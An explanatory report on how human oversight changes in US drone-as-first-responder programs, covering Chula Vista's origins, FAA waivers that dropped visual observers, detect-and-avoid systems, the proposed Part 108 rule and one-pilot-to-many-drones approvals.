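# How human-in-the-loop requirements erode in public-safety drone and robotics programs

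## What drone-first response is and where people decide in it

A drone as first responder (DFR) program keeps small camera drones at fixed points around a city and sends them to emergency calls, often ahead of the officers or firefighters. In newer programs the drones sit in docks, which are rooftop boxes that open for take-off and recharge the drones after landing. A pilot at a desk, sometimes miles away, steers the drone and watches its video, which crews on the road can also watch on a phone or car computer. Before DFR, police mostly launched drones from the trunk of a patrol car after an officer had reached the scene.

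Chula Vista, a city of about 270,000 people south of San Diego, started the first drone-first-responder (DFR) program in October 2018, and other cities are still starting them. In Sterling Heights, Michigan, drones can launch from three docks in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). Cree (2026) reported in *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls* that the Arizona city was starting a one-year trial for emergencies such as fires, serious crashes and swift-water rescues. In the same week, O'Kelley (2026) reported in *Phoenix police and fire departments launch drone-first-responder program to arrive at scenes* that the two departments were starting a joint program.

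A person may make seven decisions between the phone call and the landing: whether the alert is genuine, whether to launch, how to fly, whether the sky is clear of other aircraft, what to film, how to interpret the footage, and whether to use force. Some of these decisions are more automated than others, so a department can truthfully claim human control over one while software handles another.

### One call, from phone to landing

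In 2019 a caller told a Chula Vista dispatcher that a man outside a taco shop was waving something shaped like a pistol and frightening people. The caller thought it might be a lighter. Normally the call-taker types such details into the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system, which is used to log calls and assign responders, and the call waits there until officers are free. Fritz Reber, a retired captain, conceived the Chula Vista program and later worked for the drone companies Skydio and Flock Safety. In a sponsored Police1 article, *Deploying a drone as a first responder*, he wrote that nobody had time to think about a call while it waited in that queue.

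This time a police officer, whom the department calls a teleoperator, was following the incoming calls at a desktop computer. He launched a drone from a roof about half a mile away, and it was over the taco shop 84 seconds after the 911 call began, five minutes ahead of the patrol cars. He found the man at a table, zoomed in on a black object in his hand, and described the parking lot and the bystanders over the radio. The officers stopped nearby, watched the video and asked for other angles. Then the man lit a cigarette with the object. The officers went in, detained him safely and arrested him for being under the influence of narcotics. This account comes from *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020), the Chula Vista Police Department's own entry for a policing award, and the department chose a call that went well.

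Nobody confirmed the caller's report before take-off; the drone was sent to check it. That is reasonable when a person has phoned and a dispatcher can keep asking questions. With a gunshot detector, the dispatcher has nobody to ask. Sensors of that kind are the usual trigger for what *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for police from the justice-technology testing center CJTTEC, calls autonomous launch, in which the drone takes off and flies to the incident with minimal human intervention. In the guide's other two modes, a pilot launches the drone, either from beside it or from a remote center.

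The person who decides whether to launch a drone has to consider wind, rain, visibility and distance as well as the call itself. When several calls arrive together, someone also has to rank them, or divert a drone in flight to a worse emergency. In Miami Beach, Florida, the police department's civilian drone pilots still fly most missions by hand, because the streets are narrow and the pilots work closely with officers. But CJTTEC reports that the department has been testing a feature in which an officer who asks for backup at a traffic stop automatically gets a drone, guided by the location signal from the officer's body camera. A human request still starts that flight, but the officer making it is at the roadside and isn't checking the weather or the airspace.

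Flying has become the easiest part to hand over to software. The Chula Vista teleoperator could steer with keyboard and mouse or drop a pin on a map and let the software fly the drone there. In Campbell, California, the dock opens and the drone follows a pre-programmed route to the call, according to the program's manager in *Drone Debrief*, an article by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

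Operators still largely choose what to film, within department policy. *Drone as First Responder Programs* (King, Major and McCollum, 2023), a survey from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, found that some departments recorded throughout the outbound flight while others let the operator choose when to begin. Chula Vista's pilots used to fly home with the camera pointing down. Residents objected, and the department now has pilots tilt the camera up for the return trip.

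Drone video is harder to interpret than the taco-shop story suggests. King and colleagues recount a Santa Monica case in which the video showed a teenager pulling what looked like a handgun from a pocket. Later, as the teenager handled it, a gas cartridge came into view, which suggested a BB gun. Officers acting on the first few seconds would have arrived more worried than the 911 call had made them. An early view helps if someone keeps watching and is willing to correct the first report.

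In both cases, the use of force remained up to the officers on the ground. Chula Vista's policy prohibits arming the drone, as do those of Brookhaven, Georgia, and Montgomery County, Maryland. But what the teleoperator says over the radio can still influence what an armed officer expects to find.

Afterward the drone flies back to its roof or dock, and staff log the mission. Some departments also publish the flight path and the reason for the flight.

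### In the loop, on the loop, and in name only

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Oversight is *nominal* when a person is formally responsible but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome, or is not in the habit of doing so.

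These terms describe single decisions better than whole programs. If an officer in Campbell clicks to send the drone and then watches it follow its route, the launch has a human in the loop and the flight has a human on the loop. Either term can apply even when the oversight is only nominal. For example, an officer who approves every launch without reviewing it is still in the loop.

When a department automates one of the seven decisions, it can remove the person who made it, keep that person in name only, give the decision to someone elsewhere, or leave that person in real control.

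Some public-safety drone programs no longer use a visual observer, who stands outdoors, watches the sky for other aircraft and warns the drone pilot. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025), a set of answers for police and fire applicants, encourages but does not require departments to use observers, and police in Pearland, Texas, fly without them.

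The same document contains a narrow case of control in name only. A drone pilot must not endanger other aircraft, however far away the drone is. Yet a pilot who keeps the drone low among buildings may rely on a receiver that picks up the position signals many aircraft broadcast. The receiver will not detect a helicopter that broadcasts nothing, and King and colleagues point out that someone flying from indoors may not realize a helicopter is near unless the drone's camera happens to catch it. The FAA relies mainly on the buildings to keep the two apart. That may well be safe enough, but the pilot remains responsible for safety around such a helicopter even though the pilot's vigilance adds little to it.

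In Chula Vista, steering moved from the roof where the drone took off to a desk downstairs. In Brookhaven, by contrast, a person has kept real control of the launch. An operator there listens to the 911 call live and uses a mental checklist: the type of call, the line of sight, officer safety, and whether a drone could arrive early enough to help. If the operator decides to send a drone, they ask a pilot on a rooftop to launch it. The operator has first-hand information and can decide against a flight by not requesting it.

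### Who did what in Chula Vista

The Chula Vista program began as an attempt to let an experienced officer see a scene early. In September 2016, police in a neighboring city shot and killed an unarmed man with a history of mental illness, and violent protests followed. That fall, Chula Vista tried sending a plainclothes officer in an unmarked car to the riskiest calls to watch quietly and guide the uniformed officers in. Police1 reports that after three months Reber thought the idea was sound, but a single officer could not consistently arrive first across a whole city. A drone could fly over the traffic. The department met Cape, a software company whose product let people fly drones over the internet, and together they joined a federal trial of new uses for drones. The first mission flew from the roof of police headquarters on October 22, 2018. At first the drones operated 40 hours a week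 and covered a radius of about a mile.

Two people ran each flight. The remote pilot in command, who was legally responsible for the flight, stood on the roof, prepared the drone, changed its batteries and watched the airspace. This pilot had a federal drone certificate and, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Teleoperated Drones Help Police Tailor Responses*, was a civilian. The teleoperator, a sworn officer working indoors, made nearly all the decisions about the emergency. The officer chose calls from the computer-aided dispatch queue, launched and flew the drone, operated the camera and talked to the patrol cars.

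Before handing over the controls, the pilot on the roof set electronic limits on where the drone could go. If another aircraft appeared, the pilot could take back full control at once with a mode switch or a small movement of the stick. Kabe Termes, a director at Cape, explained this arrangement in *These police drones are first on the scene*, published by AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. He said the drone was "pretty damn hard to see" at a mile, though he maintained that he could still spot a crewed aircraft in the area. Termes had a product to sell and wanted permission to fly two or three miles out, but in any program a person on a roof can protect only the airspace they can see.

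People's roles changed as the program grew. By 2022 the Chula Vista Police Department had four launch sites, flew seven days a week and had permission to fly three miles out, according to its own presentation (2022). A contractor, Flying Lion, supplied the pilots in command. In a notice marking its 20,000th mission, the department said that the teleoperator now hears the 911 call in real time and can often send a drone before a dispatcher has assigned the call to anyone.

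### How many programs there are

Departments need a waiver to fly a drone farther than the pilot can see, known as flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). A waiver is FAA permission to depart from a flight rule under stated conditions. The FAA granted 976 waivers for DFR from 2018 to April 2025, then simplified the application. By February 2026, more than 1,000 agencies had received waivers under the new process. These figures come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group critical of the programs, which obtained the list of agencies through a public-records request. By the end of November 2026, the FAA's public list of waivers had 1,600 entries.

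An agency can hold a waiver, which lasts 48 months, without running a program or even owning a dock. Waiver holders include fire departments, universities and federal bodies such as the Drug Enforcement Administration, as well as city police. Nobody seems to have a firm count of active programs, partly because the FAA treats DFR as "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations" and has no separate category for it. King and colleagues knew of at least 16 police departments with active programs in August 2023. CJTTEC, writing after the 2025 change, put the number at several dozen, out of roughly 1,700 agencies that used drones.

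Flights may be a better measure than permits, but the only national figure comes from a vendor. Axon, which makes police equipment and sells DFR systems, told shareholders in 2026 that a DFR mission starts about every 30 seconds in the United States (DroneXL, 2026). That would be close to 2,900 flights a day.

### Why departments want it, and what the people cost

The first attraction of drones is their speed, especially for a police department that cannot hire more officers. In New Orleans the average police response time rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes in 2023, and in New York City it rose from 18 to 33 minutes. CJTTEC attributes the slowdown largely to the loss of officers. Brookhaven's drones answered more than 1,700 calls in 2024, arrived first at 72% of them, and averaged 70 seconds to arrive.

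The second is that drone teams can close some calls without sending a patrol car. Chula Vista's teleoperators did this for 589 of their first 2,500 or so calls, nearly a quarter. Pearland's former program head gives a similar share, 24% to 25%, and Elizabeth, New Jersey, reported 21% of 1,400 calls in 2022. Fort Wayne, Indiana, called officers off in 12 of its first 100 flights. A fight in a park would normally take at least two officers, but if the drone shows that everyone has left, they can go elsewhere. These percentages depend heavily on which calls a department chooses, though, and one that sends its drones to minor complaints will close more of them from the air.

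A drone can also warn officers before they arrive, as at the taco shop. This benefit is the most persuasive but the least measured. King and colleagues found plenty of anecdotes but little hard data from anyone outside the departments, and called for independent research. The case for arriving early is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from people who run or sell the programs.

All three benefits grow with the number of drones ready to fly and the hours they are on call. Under the original staffing, each launch site needed a person outdoors. Chula Vista's drones cost about $35,000 each with cameras and software, while staffing the pilots at its four launch sites cost about $400,000 a year. In Clovis, California, the roof could reach 110 degrees in summer, too hot for the pilot and the drone. The department suspended its program, citing both the heat and staffing problems. King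 and colleagues identified rooftop pilots and observers as the most expensive part of DFR, and technology to replace them as its most promising development. They also reported that the people running the programs did not want trained human judgment to "take a back seat" to the technology.

In the program's early months, Vern Sallee, Chula Vista's captain of operations, told Inside Unmanned Systems, "We need it to be far more automated." He estimated that two or three pilots and nine or ten launch sites could serve the whole city if the department found a way to do without rooftop observers.

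## How flight rules came to need fewer observers and pilots

Much of US drone regulation is meant to keep drones from hitting other aircraft. Part 91 of the federal aviation regulations, which governs police and fire drones when they fly as government aircraft, requires pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. The FAA accepts that drone pilots cannot comply because they are not inside the drone, so someone on the ground has had to keep watch instead. Since 2020 the FAA has let a growing number of departments fly without a separate lookout, and its proposed next rule, Part 108, would not require a licensed pilot either.

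### From the pilot's eyes to the radar

Since 2016, Part 107, the FAA's general rule for small drones, has required that the pilot or an observer be able to see the drone with the naked eye throughout the flight. A person watching the drone can tell where it is and which way it is heading, and has a chance of noticing a helicopter coming toward it. A police department can fly under Part 107 or, as a government body, under Part 91, but under either it needs a waiver to fly a drone beyond sight.

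The first DFR permissions separated steering the drone from watching the sky. In Chula Vista, the officer indoors steered by video and a map, so the pilot on the roof mainly had to watch the sky. Departments soon looked for a way to do without the second person.

In 2020 the FAA began to offer a "tactical" beyond-visual-line-of-sight (BVLOS) waiver for emergencies that threatened life. An officer at a standoff could fly a drone around the back of a house without posting a colleague there to watch it. The drone had to stay within 1,500 feet of the pilot and close to buildings or trees, where crewed aircraft seldom fly. Flying near these obstacles replaced the observer as the way to avoid other aircraft, and the danger to life justified the remaining risk. Later waivers still relied on obstacles but no longer required an emergency.

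Campbell, California, replaced the human observer with a radar that served as a "virtual visual observer" and searched the sky for aircraft. The pilot remained responsible for moving the drone out of the way. The New York Police Department also obtained approval to fly without observers, over a city with heavy helicopter traffic. Police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, received a waiver in December 2024, but each of these approvals was still an exception for a single department.

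### How detect-and-avoid works

Detect-and-avoid equipment finds other aircraft and keeps the drone clear of them. It divides the observer's job into steps, and each step can fail separately.

The first is to find the other aircraft. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists GPS-based broadcasts, sensors and radar as the existing methods. The broadcast system is called Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B Out determines its position by GPS and transmits it to ADS-B In receivers on the drone or on the ground. This is cheap and accurate, but it finds only "cooperative" aircraft, meaning those that broadcast. Many balloons, gliders and paramotors have no electrical system to power a transmitter, so a department needs radar, microphones, cameras or some combination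 to find them.

Next, software joins successive detections into a track and tries to discard birds and other clutter. It uses the track to estimate the aircraft's speed and direction, then projects the paths of the aircraft and the drone to calculate how closely they will pass. If the gap is smaller than a set safety distance, the system raises an alert.

Then the drone has to get out of the way, usually by descending, stopping behind a building or landing. A pilot who does this after an alert is still in control, but if the software does it, the human is on the loop and may learn of the encounter only when the drone starts to descend.

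Early detection gives everyone more time. A helicopter at 120 knots covers two nautical miles in a minute, so a radar that detects it at that distance gives the pilot of a hovering drone about 60 seconds. An observer who notices it at half a mile gives the pilot 15 seconds, and the radio call takes up part of that.

Engineers can compare these systems by their *risk ratio*, which is the chance of a near collision with the system in use divided by the chance without it. A ratio of 0.1 means the system prevents nine in ten near collisions, and a ratio of 1 means it doesn't reduce the risk. ASSURE (2021), a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA, ran flight tests to help validate low-altitude detect-and-avoid standards. Its analysis covered both risk ratios and how well people see aircraft.

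### How well people watch the sky

A risk ratio could be calculated for human observers too, but there is little direct evidence. An observer has to notice an aircraft and then judge when it will reach the drone. Vance, Wallace and colleagues tested both abilities by having ten people act as observers while an airplane made scripted close passes at a small drone. The participants reported when they could first hear and see the airplane and estimated how long it would take to arrive. The researchers compared those answers with recorded positions. A sample of ten can reveal typical mistakes but is too small to establish how often observers miss an aircraft.

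Spotting an aircraft also does not guarantee avoiding it. ASSURE's *Visual Operations Standards for UAS* reports that earlier industry research focused on whether people detected crewed aircraft. The ASSURE project also tested whether observers and pilots then kept the drone away from those aircraft.

Researchers have firmer numbers for the opposite task, spotting a small drone, which people do badly. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Study* (2019) describes an experiment by Oklahoma State and Embry-Riddle universities in which pilots preparing to land failed to see a common quadcopter approaching the flight path in 28 of 40 cases. When the drone hovered, almost nobody saw it. In a test by the Volpe Center (2019), a federal transportation research center, airport controllers spotted a drone near the airfield 19 times out of 72, or 26%, and generally overestimated its altitude. The Volpe researchers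 thought controllers would be unlikely to see a small drone even when they expected one and had little else to do.

Rooftop observers may miss fewer than 70% of helicopters, which are much larger and louder than quadcopters. Still, these results give little reason to assume that a human observer is safer than a machine. Radar works in the dark, and its performance does not depend on someone concentrating on a roof at 110 degrees. If observers are even moderately unreliable, a department that replaces them with a good radar probably makes its flights safer as well as cheaper, but most departments have not bought one.

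### One waiver for everyone

In 2025 the FAA combined its earlier permissions for public-safety agencies, including the tactical one, into a single fast-track waiver. A department emails the FAA and receives a checklist, a blank application form and a sample letter. Departments can no longer apply for the older permissions, but those that already hold them can use them until they expire.

Applicants choose between two versions. About 87% choose the one for "shielded" flight, in which nearby obstacles keep the drone away from crewed aircraft. The other 13% have detect-and-avoid systems that can find aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

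| | Shielded version | Detect-and-avoid version |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Buildings, trees and terrain | Radar, acoustic or camera system that meets industry standards |
| Height outside controlled airspace | 200 feet, or up to 100 feet above an obstacle that is within 100 feet of the drone, but never above 400 feet | 400 feet |
| Also required | ADS-B In receiver and anti-collision light | ADS-B In receiver and anti-collision light |
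| Observer | Optional | Optional |

In controlled airspace around airports, a shielded flight must stay below 200 feet or the height on the FAA's local map, whichever is lower. A department that regularly wants to fly higher than its version allows must get separate authorization from air traffic managers.

Both versions last 48 months and allow flights at any hour if visibility is at least three miles and the drone stays well clear of clouds. The department does not have to publish a notice to warn other pilots. Shielded flights have no fixed distance limit, while detect-and-avoid flights can go as far as the equipment supports. The waiver is based on one pilot per drone, and a department that wants one pilot to fly several needs a separate review.

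The anti-collision light must stay on day and night, and during night and twilight flights it must be visible from three miles. It gives the pilot of an approaching helicopter a better chance of seeing the drone, so part of the observer's job passes to someone outside the police department. The light is weak protection on its own, given how often pilots failed to see the quadcopter in the landing experiment.

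For the 87%, the FAA has replaced the observer with a rule about where to fly and a receiver that detects aircraft broadcasting their position. This is reasonable where few aircraft fly below 200 feet. It is weakest around medical and police helicopters, which descend to the same places as the drones, sometimes for the same emergency, such as a highway crash. The receiver should warn the drone pilot if the helicopter is broadcasting. Otherwise, an observer at the scene might be the only person able to warn the pilot in time, and the department is not required to post one.

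The FAA also expects departments to use the waiver for more than emergencies. It reminds applicants that "every call out is not a life-safety emergency" and advises departments planning to send a drone to every call to consider a parachute or a model that meets its standards for flight over people. Outside life-threatening emergencies, the waiver restricts which drones can fly over people, but it does not limit the types of calls for which a department can fly a drone out of sight.

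### What Part 108 would change

Waivers allow BVLOS flight only as an exception, so in 2024 Congress told the FAA to write a rule for routine BVLOS flight. The agency published its proposal, Part 108, on August 7, 2025. According to the US Department of Transportation's summary, the proposal is meant to create "a predictable and clear pathway for safe, routine, and scalable" drone operations. These include deliveries, farming, surveying and "civic interest" flights, a category that covers public safety.

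The proposal divides the work of today's remote pilot in command between two positions. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an *operations supervisor* would be responsible for safety and security across the organization and make sure staff were properly trained. *Flight coordinators* would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, so a flight coordinator might not have to pass a federal exam about airspace or weather. The Transportation Security Administration would vet both, possibly with fingerprints and a criminal-record check.

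The aircraft would have what the FAA calls *simplified user interaction*, meaning the coordinator would give the drone a few high-level commands and software would fly it. Manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards accepted by the FAA, and specialized data companies could help keep drones apart. Commercial UAV News described the change as a move from certifying individual pilots to holding the operating organization accountable.

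In some ways the proposal is stricter than the 2025 waiver. Over the most densely populated areas, and in the controlled airspace around busy airports, a Part 108 drone would have to detect and avoid aircraft that do not broadcast. The waiver lets a department fly without that ability if it relies on only a receiver and the shelter of buildings. The FAA would also approve the area of each operation and require regular data from the operator. A city police department that moved from its waiver to Part 108 could therefore need a radar, even though it could fly without a licensed pilot.

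### Who gives way to whom

The FAA's proposed rule would require some manned aircraft to give way to drones. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* quotes the FAA's text, under which drones would be "required to yield to all manned aircraft broadcasting their position." Drones would also have to yield to all manned aircraft at airports and heliports, in the busier controlled airspace, and over the most densely populated areas. Anywhere else, a manned aircraft that did not broadcast its position would have to give way to the drone.

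This would place a duty on people who may be unable to carry it out. A glider pilot cannot give way to a drone without seeing it, and the pilots in the landing experiment missed most of the drones that approached them. VAI, a trade association for the helicopter industry, argued in *Part 108* that crewed aircraft should always have the right of way and that every drone should carry equipment for avoiding them. Many drone companies instead preferred that all low-flying aircraft broadcast their positions. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet, but decided against proposing it because of the cost and burden.

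The disagreement was large enough that the FAA reopened the proposal for 14 days in January 2026 to take comments on right of way and on portable, cheaper position transmitters. The reopening notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), reports about 3,100 comments in the first round, more than half of which discussed right of way. FLYING Magazine reported over a million, possibly because it counted duplicate submissions. Some commenters said that detect-and-avoid equipment was too expensive and that nobody had adequately proved its safety value. That objection also weakens the case for replacing observers with the equipment.

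### The argument for keeping a pilot

Other critics were more concerned about the loss of manual control. "There is no room for a pilot in the loop," one told Commercial UAV News, adding that almost half a million certificated drone pilots would have no way to fly manually beyond sight under the new rule. They objected that Part 108 would rule out manual flight even for jobs that suit it, such as following a suspect between buildings, and that nobody could take manual control, as the pilot on the Chula Vista roof could, in situations the software's designers had not foreseen.

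A coalition of training, hobby and industry groups, including the Drone Service Providers Alliance, offered a counter-proposal. DroneXL's *The FAA Forgot About You in Part 108* (2025) sets it out. The groups would keep the automated route largely as the FAA proposed it and add another for low-risk flights by a licensed pilot:

- The pilot would need an extra BVLOS qualification, with a test of 40 to 60 questions and a renewal every two years.
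- The pilot would need ten hours of experience on each model of drone, compared with the five hours that the FAA proposed for flight coordinators.
- Up to half a mile away, the pilot could fly without an observer or a detection system. From half a mile to two miles, the flight would need one or the other, and beyond that a ground-based detection system.
- Shielded flights within 200 feet of a structure, trees or terrain could go farther with an ADS-B In receiver.

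The coalition calls this "human in the loop," but its plan includes simple pre-programmed routes on which the pilot would mostly watch. Although it campaigns for a human pilot, it treats observers as optional. Some members also have a commercial interest in keeping pilots. Pilot Institute, for example, sells courses for the pilot exam.

The institute also wanted flight coordinators on automated flights to hold a pilot certificate with an additional rating and pass a written FAA exam (DroneXL, 2025). The Part 107 exam is a written test that covers airspace, weather and regulations and involves no flying. A flight coordinator would need to understand these subjects when deciding whether to stop an automated flight, which weakens the argument that someone who never operates the controls does not need a pilot's license.

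The FAA publicly justifies the rule on grounds of scale and cost. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it would "reform outdated regulations that were holding innovators back" while improving safety (FAA, 2025). The FAA also argues in the fact sheet that accepting aircraft on the basis of industry standards would cut costs and speed up progress. These are reasons to automate routine flights, but they don't explain why a police operator should be unable to take manual control when a call doesn't go as planned.

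A better argument for limiting manual control is that a coordinator who has watched a screen for hours, and suddenly has to steer by a delayed video feed, may do worse than a drone that lands itself in a place chosen beforehand. The proposal would still let the coordinator order the drone to stop or return. That command can give the coordinator real control if they notice the problem in time to use it, which depends on their training and workload and on how early the system warns them.

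Departments may have practical reasons to keep their waivers. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that many public-safety agencies objected to the proposal's country-of-origin rules, because these would exclude most drones now in use.

The final rule had not appeared by December 3, 2026, and the deadline set by Congress was December 7. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the rule since July 10. The version under review could differ from the proposal on both pilots and right of way.

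### How exceptions became a template

As with BVLOS, the FAA first allowed night flights and flights over people by waiver, then wrote the accepted precautions into a general rule in 2021. This can be a sensible way to regulate a new technology, because early users take small, supervised risks and everyone else benefits from what they learn, but it works only if someone collects the results.

Under the older process, each department had to show that its precautions made up for the rule it wanted waived. Applicants found it hard to know what would satisfy the FAA, and GAO recommended in an earlier report that the agency explain this more clearly. The 2025 waiver solved that problem by relying on "pre-identified hazards, risks, and mitigations." The FAA has done most of the safety analysis before a department applies, so the applicant mainly confirms that its operation fits. A department with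 a detect-and-avoid system still has to document the equipment.

The DOT Office of Inspector General, the Transportation Department's internal auditor, reviewed the FAA's test programs. It found that the first, the Integration Pilot Program, which ended in October 2020, had results that "did not fully meet industry and participant expectations." Its successor, BEYOND, ran for four years before entering a second phase in 2025. DRONELIFE (2025), citing the inspector general's next audit, reported that BVLOS approvals for all kinds of operators rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023.

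That audit came out on June 30, 2025, after the fast-track waiver became available. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that the inspector general found progress but thought the FAA could do more to analyze its data. Mary Scott Nabers' *FAA plots course to integrate advanced drone technology into air network* lists one recommendation as putting all BVLOS flight data in a single searchable repository. The FAA had therefore standardized the police waiver before it had one place to look up how BVLOS flights had gone.

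The waiver will do little to fill that gap. Departments must report accidents and incidents, and the FAA can ask for flight records but does not require regular reports. Departments that still fly under an older permission must meet any reporting requirements in it. Without routine figures for flights and near misses, the FAA cannot easily tell whether dropping observers has made collisions more or less likely, and it seems not to have published a comparison.

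A good safety record in the test program would not settle the matter either. The US Department of Transportation said in 2026 that more than 48,000 BVLOS flights in BEYOND's first phase had helped inform the new rule. If none of them hit another aircraft, that would show with 95% confidence only that the collision rate was below about 1 in 16,000 flights. A rate just under that limit would mean a collision every five or six days at the pace Axon gave for DFR missions, roughly 2,900 a day. The true rate is probably far lower, but 48,000 flights are too few to prove it, and they were not all police flights among city buildings.

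In February 2026, GAO was still asking for a plan. It recommended that the FAA's planning address how drones will communicate with and avoid other aircraft, and the Transportation Department accepted the recommendation. By then, more than 1,000 agencies had permission to fly under the new process.

Part 108 would produce better data if the final rule keeps the reporting requirements. Operators would report each drone's flight hours to the FAA, along with losses of control, unplanned landings and failures of automated data services. The coalition that wants to keep a pilot in the loop opposes routine reporting on this scale because, it says, the agency would be overwhelmed with low-value information. It wants reports limited to incidents, anomalies and safety-relevant performance. The FAA's fact sheet does not list near misses with crewed aircraft among the events operators would have to report.

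## How many drones one pilot can supervise

The FAA's standard waiver for police and fire departments assumes one pilot for each drone in the air. In September 2025 the agency let a single pilot at the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department supervise four. A dozen more departments followed within six months, and private operators now have permission for six or 20 per pilot. How many drones a person can supervise depends on what the drones are doing. One person may be able to supervise many drones patrolling a fence, but the lead pilot in Las Vegas does not think anyone can handle four emergencies at once.

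### From four drones to twenty

Las Vegas flies drones made by Skydio, which also helps its customers apply for waivers. Skydio's *Part 107 Certificate of Waiver* lists the main terms of the Las Vegas approval. The drones may fly up to three miles, must stay below 200 feet unless they are within 50 feet of a structure, and may fly over people only if equipped with a parachute. They may fly in visibility as low as half a mile.

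The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026. In March the FAA approved 12 more police departments and sheriff's offices, including those of New York City, San Francisco, Omaha and Brookhaven. Player and Stoltz (2026), who work on regulation at Skydio, call the process streamlined in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*. In Skydio's webinar *Scaling DFR* (2026) that month, Stoltz said a department emails the FAA four documents, three of which are the same as for a single drone. Skydio writes the fourth for the department, answering FAA questions about how the system controls several drones, keeps them apart and helps the pilot avoid other aircraft. The new waivers also reduce the required visibility from three miles to one, so a pilot may have more drones to supervise in worse weather.

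FAA official John Meehan described a less routine process at a public-safety drone conference. He said the agency still reviewed these requests case by case and typically limited them to about four drones per pilot, Zoldi reports in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*. Meehan said no single template could work because manufacturers' software differs so much. Both descriptions could be accurate if the paperwork is standard for Skydio customers and the FAA still reviews each application. DroneXL (2026) noted that Skydio did not publish the conditions of the 12 waivers with its announcement, so outsiders cannot easily check.

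Private security companies have moved at least as fast. Titan Protection, based in Kansas City, can have one pilot oversee four drones across several states, according to DroneLife's *Titan Protection Receives FAA Approval for One-to-Many Drone Operations* (2026). In May, Sunflower Labs (2026) announced that it had permission for one pilot to oversee six. Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reports the company's claim that one pilot can support at least 18 installed drones, because each flies for up to eight hours a day. This is true only if someone is at the desk 24 hours a day and six drones are always in the air.

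### What the waivers ask of the pilot

Two waivers for private operators show the FAA's conditions in full. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) lets a pilot at Enhanced Patrol, a Tennessee company, fly six drones at once. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), which took effect in July, lets a pilot at Skydio fly 20. In both cases, the drones normally follow pre-planned routes within a site's boundaries, though the pilot may fly manually when necessary. Pre-planned flights of this kind are much easier to supervise than a police call.

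Most of the conditions on flying several drones concern the equipment. A failure in one drone must not affect the others, and each needs an independent system that can end its flight safely if the main controls fail. The control station has to alert the pilot, by sound or on screen, when a drone loses its connection, leaves its permitted area or faces an intruding aircraft.

Enhanced Patrol must also provide the crew described in its application and run simulations before it begins operations. If it uses an electronic observer, who monitors the detection equipment, that person must work in the same operations center as the pilot. Any flight over people or occupied vehicles needs at least one visual observer who can warn the pilot immediately. The police waiver for a single drone makes observers optional, so in this respect the FAA requires more of a security company than of a police department.

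Enhanced Patrol may hold training flights only under the ordinary Part 107 rules, which forbid one person to fly several drones at once. Its pilots can practice with six drones only in a simulator, so their first real flight with six will be on an operation. Skydio's waiver is more sensible on training because it lets experienced pilots train under the waiver's terms.

Neither waiver limits how long a pilot can sit at the screen, requires breaks, or sets a time for responding to an alert. Both require the operator to follow its application and operations manual, which may contain such rules. They also require training in crew resource management, the aviation practice of sharing work and communicating under pressure.

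The FAA's main concern is whether extra drones make a collision or an injury on the ground more likely. Meehan said applicants have to show that going from one drone to three does not increase those risks, and that the pilot can still keep track of the situation as the workload rises. The police department is responsible for whether the pilot describes a suspect correctly over the radio.

### The staffing argument

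Departments can buy docks faster than they can hire pilots. In the webinar, Stoltz modeled a medium-sized city with 18 docks operating around the clock at five sites. With one drone per pilot, the city needs an average of three pilots on duty, or about 15 on the payroll, who account for roughly 40% of the program's cost. If each pilot can fly several drones at once, the city needs an average of two on duty, and the program's total cost falls by 10%.

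Even by the manufacturer's figures, each pilot does about 50% more than before, far less than four times as much. Most docks are idle at any given moment, so the higher limit helps mainly in busy hours.

Skydio sometimes overstates the problem by counting a pilot for every dock, when a department needs one only for each drone in the air. In another Skydio webinar, *Inside LVMPD's Multi-drone DFR Operations*, the host described one-to-one staffing as 15 operators for 15 docks and said that this "totally breaks" at 168. By the company's own model, 18 docks need three pilots on duty when each pilot flies a single drone.

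The Las Vegas police department is short of pilots. It has 38 docks at 12 sites and usually four pilots on shift, one police officer and three civilians. At one point, two pilots covered more than 30 docks on the night shift. The department flew about 10,000 missions in 2025 and expected roughly double that in 2026, according to Gov1's *LVMPD unveils new Fusion Watch Center, drone skyports* (2026). Joseph Russie, the lead pilot, said that the number of flights would easily double if the staff doubled, and that the pace was wearing down some of the civilian pilots. The department plans to hire eight more people.

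Extra drones could add to the strain on a tired pilot, but the software that comes with them relieves some of it. Russie called the automatic return flight a "huge stress reliever." Without it, he had to wait for one drone to land before sending another to a more urgent call.

### How pilots use the extra drones

Russie mostly uses a second drone to replace the first. When the first drone's battery runs low over a barricaded house, he sends another, moves it into position and checks that its camera has the house in view. Then he orders the first drone home and keeps "a loose eye" on it while the software flies it around buildings and lands it. He has two drones in the air but only one scene to follow. This seems clearly better than losing sight of the house for several minutes.

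In *Multi-Drone Operations*, Charlton gives Skydio's view of which multi-drone uses most departments should try first. She suggests replacing one drone with another, flying one drone outside a building and another inside, and sending a second drone to a nearby call "when workload and policy allow." She says departments also need rules on when not to use several drones, because a waiver permits an operation but doesn't make it safe. Sujoy Banerjee, a product director at Skydio, said most multi-drone flying is an overlap of a minute or two while one drone replaces another or heads to the next call.

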